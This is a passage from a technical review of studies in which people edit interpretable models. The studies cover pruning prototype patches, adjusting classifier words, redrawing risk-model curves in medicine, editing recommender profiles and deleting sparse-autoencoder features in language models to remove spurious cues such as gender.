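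| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple deletion | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 points ± 2.9 |
| Deletion, then retraining the last layer | 8.4 minutes ± 0.2 | −0.6 points ± 0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes ± 1.3 | −0.5 points ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes ± 52.4 | +0.8 points ± 10.4 |

The validation images had no squares, so they resemble a target domain where the shortcut has disappeared, and a real repair should have raised accuracy on them. None of the three faster methods raised it. ProtoPDebug's average gain is less than half its standard error, which is consistent with no change. For some participants' deletions, its models were much worse than the original.

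A likely reason is that a patch for an orange square has little to match in a picture without one. The patch does harm mainly when an orange square appears beside the wrong bird, and the study contained no such pictures. Nauta and colleagues created this situation by pasting charts into malignant images, so their experiment could show a repair. The figures from the user study show that people could remove the squares' influence with almost no loss of accuracy, but not how many errors this prevented.

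New weights also could not undo the squares' effect on training. If the square was enough to identify a species, training did little to make the network learn good patches for the bird itself. ProtoPDebug can learn new patches, which may be why its results ranged so widely.

The loss from simple deletion fits the explanation that pruning upsets the balance between classes. Even in a picture without a square, some region will resemble the patch a little, so deleting the patch lowers its species' score on every picture. Adjusting the other weights recovered nearly all of the 6.4 points. This is the best evidence so far, from real users' choices, that a deletion needs some compensation in the remaining weights. No one tested here whether Yuksekgonul and colleagues' simpler rescaling would have been enough.

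Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether the models still had patches that focused on the squares, using the deletions of one randomly chosen participant who had found all 27 clearly faulty patches. ProtoPDebug's model still had 21, or 6.3% of its patches. Proto-RSet's model had 7, or 0.5%, all of which the participant had overlooked.

The task was easier than finding an unknown fault. The researchers told participants to look for coloured squares and discarded the work of those who did it badly. Proto-RSet's time of 2.1 minutes covers all the updates during a session, while the other methods' times cover only one run. The estimate that it was about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug is therefore cautious. On the same basis, it was only 4 times faster than retraining the last layer, with about the same accuracy.

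### What the warning means

Donnelly and colleagues tested the warning on a model that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. Though not dermatologists, they judged that 10 of its 21 patches either missed the lesion or duplicated another patch. Proto-RSet let them delete nine, which raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but warned that no acceptable model could do without the tenth. When they deleted all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

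So the warning correctly predicted a large loss on images from the same collection. It can't predict what would happen on images from other collections, because it depends only on the training loss. Suppose every table in the training images stands next to a dog. The dog patch then fits the training data very well, and deleting it may trigger a warning because the shortcut is so strong, even though this is the deletion a user would most want to make. Donnelly and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their user study, where they raised the limit on the loss from 10% to 20% above the minimum because the squares had made training loss less reliable.

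A warning therefore suggests that the model lacks alternatives to the patch, rather than that the patch should be kept. Proto-RSet can add alternatives. In a follow-up, the researchers drew 25 new patches at random from the training images and recomputed the set. They then deleted the nine new patches that fell mostly on the background, along with all ten of the original suspect patches. The resulting model had 27 patches and the same test accuracy as the original.

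This goes further than reweighting the old patches because it gives the last layer new patches to use without retraining the network. It requires access to the training images, and someone has to inspect the new patches too. It also works only if the network already represents the missing feature well enough for one of its regions to serve as a patch.

### Splitting a patch that mixes two things

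A patch can respond to two different things, such as a bird's feet and the branch under them. Deleting it by setting its weight to zero removes the useful evidence (the feet) along with the spurious cue (the branch). YoursProtoP, the method in *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), lets users split such a patch instead. It changes how a PIP-Net detects concepts, which neither a local intervention nor a change of weights can do.

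The user sees the ten image regions that best match a patch and labels each one "concept A", "concept B" or "something else". YoursProtoP copies the patch and freezes the rest of the network. It then trains the original to respond to A and the copy to respond to B, while keeping both responses low on regions that belong to other patches. Finally, it refits the weights of the two patches in one pass through the data. An automatic search finds candidates for splitting, which are patches whose best matches fall into clearly separate groups.

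Michalski and colleagues tested this with 54 people from Prolific, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Every participant judged ten patches that the search had picked out as the most mixed:

| Images | Patches judged mixed | Splits judged an improvement | Agreement between participants | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
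| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

People evidently could split patches quickly, and they largely agreed on how to split the bird and car patches. Michalski and colleagues suggest that agreement may have been lower on pets because many of those patches mixed more than two things. The ratings of the results are weaker evidence, because participants rated splits they had just designed themselves and had no other split, such as a random one, to compare them with.

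Splitting patches did not improve accuracy. When the program chose and split ten patches in the bird model by itself, accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On computer-generated pictures of birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Michalski and colleagues wanted explanations that were easier to understand, and they did not ask participants to remove a spurious cue. No one has yet tested whether splitting the feet from the branch and deleting only the branch would make the model more reliable.

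## People editing text classifiers, recommenders and risk models

People who edit an image model must first work out what each concept stands for. This is easier in models that use words or clinical measurements, which already mean something to the editor. Researchers also began testing edits to these models years before anyone tried global edits on concept bottleneck models.

### Adjusting the words an email program relies on

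In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues describe an email program they built to sort messages into two folders. The program shows users the words behind each prediction, and users correct it by changing those words. The researchers call this exchange explanatory debugging.

The program uses a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word occurs in the labelled messages of each class. It estimates the probability of a word in a class as

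(F + p) / (sum of F + p over all the words the model uses)

where F is the word's count and p is a constant, normally 1, that keeps the probability above zero. To score a class, it multiplies the probabilities of the words in a message by the class's share of the labelled messages.

Users change p by dragging a bar. Suppose the model uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in the hockey messages and 40 times in the baseball messages. "Stanley" occurs three times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball messages. With p set to 1 for every word, its probability is 4/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball, so one mention makes hockey four times as likely. If a user raises p for "stanley" in hockey to 5, the probability becomes 8/54 and the ratio rises to 7.4. This edit is global because it affects every message that contains the word. Users can also add and delete words. Deleting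 a word requires no separate rescaling here, because the probabilities of the remaining words in each class still add up to one.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version in which they could only label messages. Both groups started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. On average, the first group added 34.5 words, removed 8.2, made 18.3 adjustments and labelled 47 messages. The second group labelled 182 messages. The final F1 scores were:

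| Words in the model | Labelling only | Editing words and labelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten chosen automatically, or the user's own list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| All words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The first row describes the models people worked with. Kulesza and colleagues computed the second row afterwards from the labels alone. The ten-word limit had clearly held back the group that only labelled. Even in the editing group, a model that used the labels alone with all the words was slightly better than one that used the labels and edits with a short list.

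The word edits improved a model that used few words, but the study doesn't show that they would improve one that used all the words. Each action by the editing group raised F1 by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.16 for the other group. The editing group also understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, compared with 10.4 for the other group. All the messages came from one collection, so the study did not test whether people can remove a cue that fails in other collections.

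### Removing words one at a time

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, got a much less encouraging result. They asked 25 students and researchers who knew some machine learning to each edit a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, trained on 400 reviews using about 6,460 words and short phrases as features.

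The participants saw 56 of the most informative features, one at a time. For each, the program showed the model's F1 score with and without that feature on 100 development reviews that were not in the training set. If a participant judged the feature irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the model before showing the next one. After all 56 decisions, the average F1 score on the development reviews had risen from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 new reviews, it had fallen from 0.774 to 0.763, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

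These edits were global, but Wu and colleagues call the decisions behind them local because people made each one by considering only a single word and the current state of the model.

They explain the result mainly by overfitting. Every decision used the same 100 reviews, so removing a word could raise the score just by suiting those reviews. The scores with and without a word differed by 4 to 5 points on average, or about four or five reviews. Removing one feature out of thousands should rarely matter that much, so a good part of these differences was probably noise. Anyone who keeps the removals that raise the score will therefore keep some that raised it only by chance.

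But the participants didn't follow the scores closely. They removed 28.3 words on average, and the scores also favoured removing 14.2 of these. If they had ignored the scores, the expected overlap would have been about 13. In a statistical model of their choices, a word's emotional tone had about three times as much influence as its score. In a separate experiment, 100 crowdworkers judged words shown with invented scores, and weighed tone and score in much the same way. Overfitting to the scores may therefore explain only part of the result. Wu and colleagues describe the effect on new reviews as largely random, and could not find what distinguished the participants whose models improved.

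They also ran 97,200 simulations with different datasets, algorithms and rules for choosing features. None of the rules reliably helped. Simulated edits helped slightly with 500 reviews or messages for training and development, and hurt slightly with 5,000. This fits the email study, where people started with only ten labelled messages, so their knowledge could add more.

The study's new reviews came from the same source as its training reviews, so a word that predicted the label in one set would usually predict it in the other, and there was little to gain from removing it. The study therefore doesn't show that people are bad at removing spurious concepts. The volunteers in the 2022 study of post-hoc models had a planted fault to remove, and they saw no accuracy figures, so they could not overfit in the way Wu and colleagues describe. The lesson for anyone building an editing tool is to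 keep a final test set that the person editing never sees. Wu and colleagues also suggest giving users an overview of the whole model before asking them for changes.

### Disabling features and testing on another domain

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) gives users such an overview. The paper cites Wu and colleagues to warn against collecting feedback on individual predictions, although the participants in that study judged words. FIND instead asks people about the features that a neural network has learned.

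The network computes 30 features for each text. Each feature responds to phrases of two, three or four words, and a linear layer turns the features into class probabilities. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the training phrases that triggered it, with stronger triggers in larger type. Ten crowdworkers then chose the class that the cloud seemed to support, or said that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the model's weights favoured, the researchers disabled the feature:

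class probabilities = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of features, W holds the weights and b the constants. Q is a grid of ones with a column of zeros for each disabled feature, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry. Softmax converts scores to probabilities. So far this is the same as pruning a concept for all classes. The researchers then refitted the remaining weights on the original training data, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

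In one test, the model learned to separate forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of its features for atheism had picked up the names of people who posted in the forum, such as Keith and Schneider. The crowdworkers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. In another test, the model learned to judge reviews of clothing, and the votes disabled six features. One of them responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews. The F1 scores, averaged over the classes and over three trained models, were:

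| Training texts | Test texts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum posts on religion | Forum posts on religion | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Forum posts on religion | Websites on religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The gain on data from another domain was large for the religious texts, where the names helped in the forum but not on other websites, and small for the reviews, where the model had learned few misleading cues. In both cases, accuracy fell slightly on texts like those used in training, so a developer who tested only on such texts would have rejected both edits.

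The method needs the training data and a refit, but no texts from the target domain. Because the method includes the refit, the results don't show what deletion alone would have achieved. The comparison also lacks a version with 14 random features disabled and the rest refitted.

An earlier experiment suggests that the crowdworkers' judgements were informative. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained models on 500 restaurant reviews and sorted the 30 features into three groups of ten by how well people thought each one supported its class. Disabling the worst-rated group raised F1 from 0.732 to 0.743, while disabling the best-rated group lowered it to 0.676. The ratings were a poor guide for a different kind of network, which reads a text word by word in both directions. Disabling that network's middle group did more harm than disabling its best-rated group, perhaps because the word clouds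 did not represent those features accurately.

A third experiment tested whether people could remove gender bias. It measured bias by adding up how far the error rates on texts that mention men and texts that mention women each were from the overall rate. For a model that classified biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, the crowdworkers' votes lowered this sum from 0.250 to 0.163 for one type of error and from 0.338 to 0.149 for the other. F1 fell by less than two points.

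For a model that detected abusive messages, the crowdworkers' votes increased the bias, from 0.232 to 0.303 for false alarms. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The crowdworkers kept these features in the model because they reasonably judged them relevant to abuse. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words, the false-alarm bias fell to 0.205, but F1 dropped from 0.783 to 0.743 because this also removed useful signals of abuse.

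Editing also takes more work as the number of features grows. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that BERT, a widely used text model, has 768 features in its last layer. People who edit the internal features of today's language models have to choose from far more.

### Editing one's own profile

In a recommender, the person who makes an edit is also the best judge of whether it worked. In *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) built a concept bottleneck model that recommends documents such as scientific papers. The model describes each user with a short list of concepts, such as "sentiment analysis", and ranks new papers by how well they match that list.

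The model first turns every sentence in the user's saved papers into a vector, and does the same for a large stock of concept names. The concepts closest to the sentences form the user's profile. The model then distributes the sentences among the concepts. If Q_ji is the share of sentence j assigned to concept i, and S_j is that sentence's vector, the concept's value is a weighted average:

V_i = (sum over j of Q_ji S_j) / (sum over j of Q_ji)

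A new paper ranks highly if its sentences lie close to some of these values.

Users can select a concept to get only papers related to it, or reject a concept so that the model ignores its value. They can also add, delete or rename concepts, which makes the model redistribute the sentences and recompute the values. None of this requires retraining.

Such an edit is global for the user, because it changes how the model ranks every paper for them from then on. For the system as a whole, it is a local edit if each user's history counts as one input, since it replaces the concept values computed from that history. The shared parts of the model stay the same, so other people's recommendations don't change. If the model represents "sentiment analysis" incorrectly in general, every affected user must correct it separately.

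Mysore and colleagues first simulated edits for 280 user-concept pairs and measured how well the top 20 recommendations covered each concept. Selecting a concept raised its coverage from 36.7% to 49.8%. Rejecting it lowered coverage to 25.9%, so about 70% of the original coverage remained even though the user had asked for none. Papers on a rejected topic can still match the user's other concepts, just as "fur" can stand in for a deleted "dog".

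Another of their tests suggests that the values contain a lot of information beyond the concept names. When they replaced each value with the vector for the concept's name alone, a standard score for ranking quality fell from 29.4 to 12.7 on one collection of papers. This extra information comes from the user's own sentences. It resembles leakage, but here it is deliberate and makes the recommendations personal.

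Twenty computer science researchers took part in the user study. Each supplied papers or authors they were interested in and received recommendations from a pool of 100,000 papers. In an hour-long session, they judged a first list, edited their profile several times and looked at the new lists. Every participant used both the system with editable profiles and a simpler one that only let them exclude papers from their history. Mysore and colleagues report that editing the profile significantly improved the recommendations.

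This is good evidence that people can steer a model towards what they want. It is weaker evidence that they can repair a model's faults, because a user who edits their interests doesn't have to know whether a cue will hold in another domain. The participants also judged lists they had just shaped themselves, which may have made them more generous.

Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to search in *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search*. They added a component that determines when a query needs personalisation, so that users need to edit only in those cases, and tested the editable part in another user study. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) adds an editable text profile to seven existing kinds of recommender for clothes, film trailers and music. Edits moved the recommendations in the intended direction without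 significantly reducing their quality. These tests measured control, so whether people prefer the results remains an open question.

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender in which a user's explicit edits take lasting precedence over the interests the system infers. Without such a rule, new clicks could gradually undo a correction. Kulesza and colleagues dealt with the same problem in their email program by recalculating p as users labelled more messages, so that earlier adjustments kept their relative weight.

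### Redrawing the curves of a medical risk model

The most detailed account of experts editing a model comes from Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*. Their tool, GAM Changer, works on generalized additive models, which compute a risk as

log-odds of the outcome = constant + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_k(x_k)

Each x is a measurement such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that shows how much that measurement adds to the risk. A user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it, makes it rise steadily or sets it to zero. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy on a set of patients, overall and for those the edit affects. It also records every change so users can undo it.

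Two physicians on the research team helped edit two models. The first predicted whether children in hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, using the records of 26,564 patients. Its predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F for no physiological reason, so the team smoothed out the peak. They also removed a dip in risk between 103 and 104°F, because they suspected that doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down and that this delay had made these children look healthier in the data.

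For very low blood pressure, the predicted risk fell as the pressure dropped further. The physician knew that many such readings are measurement errors and that raising the risk might cause false alarms, but raised it anyway because missing a case of sepsis seemed worse. For the same reason, the physician left a suspicious jump in risk at very high blood pressure unchanged.

The second model predicted deaths from pneumonia and was built from the records of 14,199 patients. Its predicted risk dropped sharply for people over 100, so the team set it to the level of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients they checked, both among the 28 whom the edit affected. The model also predicted that asthma lowers the risk of death, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively. The team set the effect of asthma to zero.

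The asthma edit shows why accuracy can be a poor guide. The link between asthma and survival holds in the hospital's records and would hold in any test set drawn from them. It would break if the hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, because asthmatic patients might then lose the early care that had protected them. The target domain exists only once the model is in use, so nobody can collect data from it beforehand, and an editor has to rely on knowledge of how the hospital works.

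Setting the effect to zero was also safer here than in most post-hoc models. The tool centres each curve on zero, so removing one doesn't change the general level of risk.

Seven data scientists then tried the tool for about an hour each on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. They rated it 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 out of 7 for enjoyment. They did not agree on what to change. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One wanted a consistent trend, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third participant said they would need to ask finance experts first.

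Some participants already edited models at work for legal reasons. Lenders in the United States must explain refusals to applicants, and a curve with an odd dip is hard to explain. Removing the dip can therefore help the lender even if it doesn't make the model's predictions more accurate.

Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the edits led to better outcomes for patients or borrowers. One data scientist said smoothing curves had improved accuracy in their own deployed models, but gave no figures. The researchers planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time.

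## Removing interpretable features from language models

The physicians who edited the sepsis model could easily find the curve for temperature because each curve belonged to a measurement they knew. A language model's internal activity has no such labels. At any point in a text, it is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. Anyone who wants to delete a concept must first find units that represent concepts.

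### Turning a network's activity into features

A sparse autoencoder, like the one behind Rao and colleagues' bird classifier, rewrites this activity as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders at every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. If x is the activity at one place in the network, the autoencoder writes it as

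x = f_1(x) v_1 + f_2(x) v_2 + … + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a fixed direction of length 1, f_i(x) is the value of feature i, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, meaning whatever the features fail to reproduce. Training minimises

(size of the error) + λ × (|f_1(x)| + |f_2(x)| + …)

The sum of absolute values pushes most features to zero. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in x, but on average only 3 to 215 of them were active at once, depending on the autoencoder's place in the network. People or language models label the features only after training, mainly by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly.

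Switching off a feature means subtracting f_i(x) v_i from the activity and letting the rest of the network run as usual. If this happens on every text, it is a global edit. When a linear classifier with weights p reads the same activity, the edit is equivalent to pruning, because the classifier's score is (apart from its own constant)

p·x = f_1(x) (p·v_1) + f_2(x) (p·v_2) + … + p·b + p·ε(x)

Switching a feature off has the same effect as setting its weight, p·v_i, to zero. If a feature for "she" has the value 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards "nurse", switching it off lowers the score for "nurse" by 1.5.

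In a designed concept layer without a residual path, the label depends only on the concepts. Here the term p·ε(x) also reaches the label, and it may carry some of the deleted concept. The errors ε(x) accounted for 1–15% of the variation in Pythia's activity. An editor can't just discard them, because the model's performance on a grammar task dropped sharply when Marks and colleagues removed them from its main pathway. If the classifier reads a later layer than the edited one, the layers in between may also rebuild the concept from what is left.

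Sparse features have one advantage over concepts scored by CLIP. A feature's value is usually zero when its concept is absent, as with the patches in a PIP-Net, so deleting it should not change the model's output on most unrelated texts.

### Professors, nurses and gender

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method they call SHIFT. It is the closest parallel in language models to the 2022 experiments on post-hoc models. The task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A method that reweights images or texts, such as CBDebug, would not have helped because the training set had no counterexamples to upweight.

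They fitted a linear classifier to Pythia's activity in its second-to-last layer, averaged over the words of the biography. They then looked for the features that contributed most to the classifier's answers on the training set. Switching off each feature in turn would have been slow, so they estimated each feature's effect from the slope of the classifier's loss with respect to the feature's value. They averaged the slope over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero, then multiplied the average by the distance between them. This left 67 features from different parts of the network.

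For each feature, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. One of these responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". The table gives results on the balanced test set:

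| Version | Answers matching profession | Answers matching gender | Worst group, by profession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Deleted, then classifier refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using the test set's gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the test set's gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
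| Classifier on 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match the person's gender about half the time. The original figures imply that the classifier was right on about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but on only 25% of female professors and male nurses. Deleting the features changed these rates to about 93% and 85%. This closed 86% of the gap in average accuracy between the original classifier and the oracle, without retraining or data from the target domain. The researchers did need the labelled training set to find the 67 features.

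The answers matched gender even less often after refitting, probably because the deletions had left so little information about gender that profession was easier to learn. Refitting used the same biased biographies and could easily have made the model rely on gender again, much as ordinary retraining had replaced "sea" with "beach" in the post-hoc bird model.

The keyword classifier works much like a post-hoc concept model. The researchers listed 20 words, such as "triage", "surgery" and "tenure", and measured how closely the model's activity on a biography matched each one. They fitted a linear classifier to those 20 values and deleted nothing. It was about five points less accurate than SHIFT was without refitting, and its answers still matched gender 60.1% of the time, so the values for the job words carried some information about gender. But listing 20 words is far less work than interpreting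 67 features, and it doesn't require autoencoders trained on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). SHIFT is more useful when an editor can recognise a bad cue but can't list all the good ones beforehand.

### Who did the judging

Marks and colleagues made the 55 deletions themselves. They don't say how many of the six authors took part or how often they agreed. They had also planted the gender fault, so they knew what to look for. SHIFT is meant for faults that nobody has identified yet, and the experiment doesn't test how well people find those.

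The researchers' choices still compare well with a program's. The program picked the 55 features that most affected how well the answers matched gender on the balanced set, which requires labels that a real editor wouldn't have. Its choices gave the same average accuracy as the researchers', but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. The paper doesn't include a comparison with 55 features picked at random, which would have been informative because the researchers removed four-fifths of the list.

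Other people, from an online group of machine learning researchers, did rate how understandable the features were. They gave the features most involved in the profession task an average of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for individual neurons. Nobody asked them which features to delete. None of the later studies described below had outside participants choose deletions either, so there is no counterpart for language models to the 30 volunteers of 2022 or the six students who tested CBDebug.

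### Replacing the human judge

The follow-up work mostly measured the quality of autoencoders, and a human judge is too slow for that. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge. For each feature, they gave it five texts that strongly activated the feature and the five words the feature made most likely. Claude then rated the feature's relation to gender and to profession from 0 to 4. Their program took the features with the largest effect on the biased classifier and deleted those Claude rated as unrelated to profession.

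The researchers also labelled 60 examples by hand. Their agreement with Claude, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They reached these values after adjusting the prompt based on examples where the ratings differed. Claude's typical mistake was to miss a real connection. When it misses a connection to profession, the program deletes useful evidence.

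A few months later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, dropped the language model because of its cost and possible biases. They train a second classifier to predict gender and delete the features that contribute most to it. This is fast and repeatable, but the program now has gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to do without. The test therefore measures how neatly an autoencoder separates gender from profession, and nothing about whether a person or a language model could have spotted the problem. It covers four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories, where the misleading cue is whether a review is positive. The score is

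(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

By this measure, the original SHIFT experiment would score 0.86 before refitting. Automated scores can be much lower. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test on a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Deleting 10 features scored 0.174, so a user who inspected and removed them would have fixed only about a sixth of the problem. Deleting 500 scored 0.351. These scores are only loosely comparable with SHIFT's, because the models and tasks differ and SHIFT deleted features throughout the network instead of at one layer.

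One reason may be that large autoencoders split a concept into many narrow features, so someone who wants to delete "female" may have to find separate features for pronouns, first names, family roles and so on. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores fell for most designs as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, but generally improved for a design that learns broad and narrow features together.

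Chanin also found that the score is a poor guide to an autoencoder's quality. With 500 deletions, the score fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. On artificial data, where the true features are known, autoencoders that recovered them better tended to score lower when the test deleted many features. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using the score to evaluate autoencoders. Five repeated runs differed little, so the low figures for Gemma are not just noise. However, a better score doesn't necessarily mean a person would find the features easier to edit.

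Researchers have kept using this test. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) includes it and specifies that the biased classifier "is not retrained after ablation". The test therefore omits the refitting step, which raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy by 13 points.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept while the model is learning. People first identify directions in the model's activity that stand for unwanted concepts, for example with a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, the method removes the part of the activity that lies along each direction. For a single direction v of length 1, the activity becomes

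x − (v·x) v

This removes more than switching off one feature does, because other features and the error term may also contribute along v.

With the direction removed, the model can't use the concept to fit its training examples and has to fit them another way. This is meant to reduce unwanted generalisation without any examples from the target domain. But the model may learn a related cue instead, as can happen with refitting after a deletion.

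The method corrects the model globally, but it requires training data and training, so it is closer to CBDebug or ProtoPDebug than to the edits in the 2022 paper. Its success would not support the claim that users can repair a model without retraining.

### Language models built around a concept layer

Another approach is to give a language model named concepts from the beginning. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) did this for text classifiers and for models that generate text.

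To build a classifier, the researchers have ChatGPT list concepts for each class, and a program scores every training text by its similarity to each concept. They train one layer to predict those scores and a linear layer, with the same kind of weight penalty as in a post-hoc model, to predict the class from them. The classifier reached 98.1% accuracy at sorting Yelp reviews into positive and negative, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

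In one global edit, the researchers deleted the concept "overpriced", reasoning that people and places differ in what counts as expensive. This changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive, but a separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) clearly complained about prices.

Sun and colleagues don't report how the edit affected accuracy. The standard Yelp test set has 38,000 reviews, so a model with 98.1% accuracy makes about 740 errors. If they edited that model and used the whole set, nearly 2,000 of the changed predictions must have been correct before the edit, judged by the reviewers' star ratings. These changes aren't necessarily failures, because star ratings reflect price and the edit was meant to make the model ignore it. But the example demonstrates control over the model rather than repair of its errors, much like editing one's profile in a recommender.

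The other 21% of the changed reviews may have changed because of how the concepts were trained. To improve accuracy, the researchers set a concept's training score to zero on every text whose true class differed from the class ChatGPT had listed the concept under. If "overpriced" was listed under negative reviews, a positive review that complained about the price got a score of zero for "overpriced". The unit would then learn something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", and deleting it would also remove some general evidence that the review is negative. This correction raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, which suggests that the concepts picked up a good deal of information about the label this way.

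A model that writes text needs more than a list of concepts to choose the next word, so Sun and colleagues added a parallel layer of unnamed units. As expected, this residual path made the concepts less reliable for controlling the text. When they set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, the generated text matched the chosen concept 21% to 69% of the time across four datasets.

They then added a helper classifier that tried to read the concepts from the unnamed units, and training pushed those units towards values that left the helper guessing. The success rate rose to between 76% and 95%. This is good evidence that a residual path can undermine control over a concept, and that training can largely fix the problem. The same training might also help post-hoc hybrid models, although it would mean giving up the promise of editing without retraining.

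Crowdworkers rated how well the classifier's units matched their names and compared its explanations with those of another method. They gave the units an average of 4.1 out of 5 but did not edit anything.

Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, uses a language model to make a different kind of global edit: rewriting the concept definitions. The task was to identify a customer's intent from a service conversation. After seeing which conversations the classifier got wrong, the language model redefined, merged and added concepts, then scored every conversation again. The classifier's loss on 30 development conversations fell from 1.63 to 0.76. Unlike pruning, this kind of revision can fix how a concept is detected, but it needs labelled examples, and no person took part in it.

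### Simpler methods that control a model better

None of these results show that an autoencoder is the best method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

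Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, and lost even to a simple method that averages the model's activity over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the activity. Post-hoc models get their concept directions from example images in a similar way. The simple method needs labelled examples, but 144 short texts per concept were enough, and a language model wrote many of them.

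Bad labels caused part of the autoencoders' poor performance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on descriptions written by a language model. They also tuned the strength of each feature separately. With these changes, autoencoders came close to a common form of fine-tuning, though they still trailed prompting. This is further evidence that a feature may not do what its label suggests, which also matters when deleting features. The result somewhat overstates how well autoencoders would work in practice, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and the concept a user wants to remove may not have a good match.

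Both comparisons tested adding a concept, and removing one could turn out differently. Putting an instruction to ignore gender in every prompt is also a kind of global edit, but the SHIFT experiment didn't test this, and its linear classifier couldn't have followed an instruction. Someone who already has gender labels, as in the automated tests, can use them to find and remove a gender direction without an autoencoder. The case for inspecting features is strongest when nobody yet knows that gender is the problem, but no one has tested feature inspection with real users in that situation.
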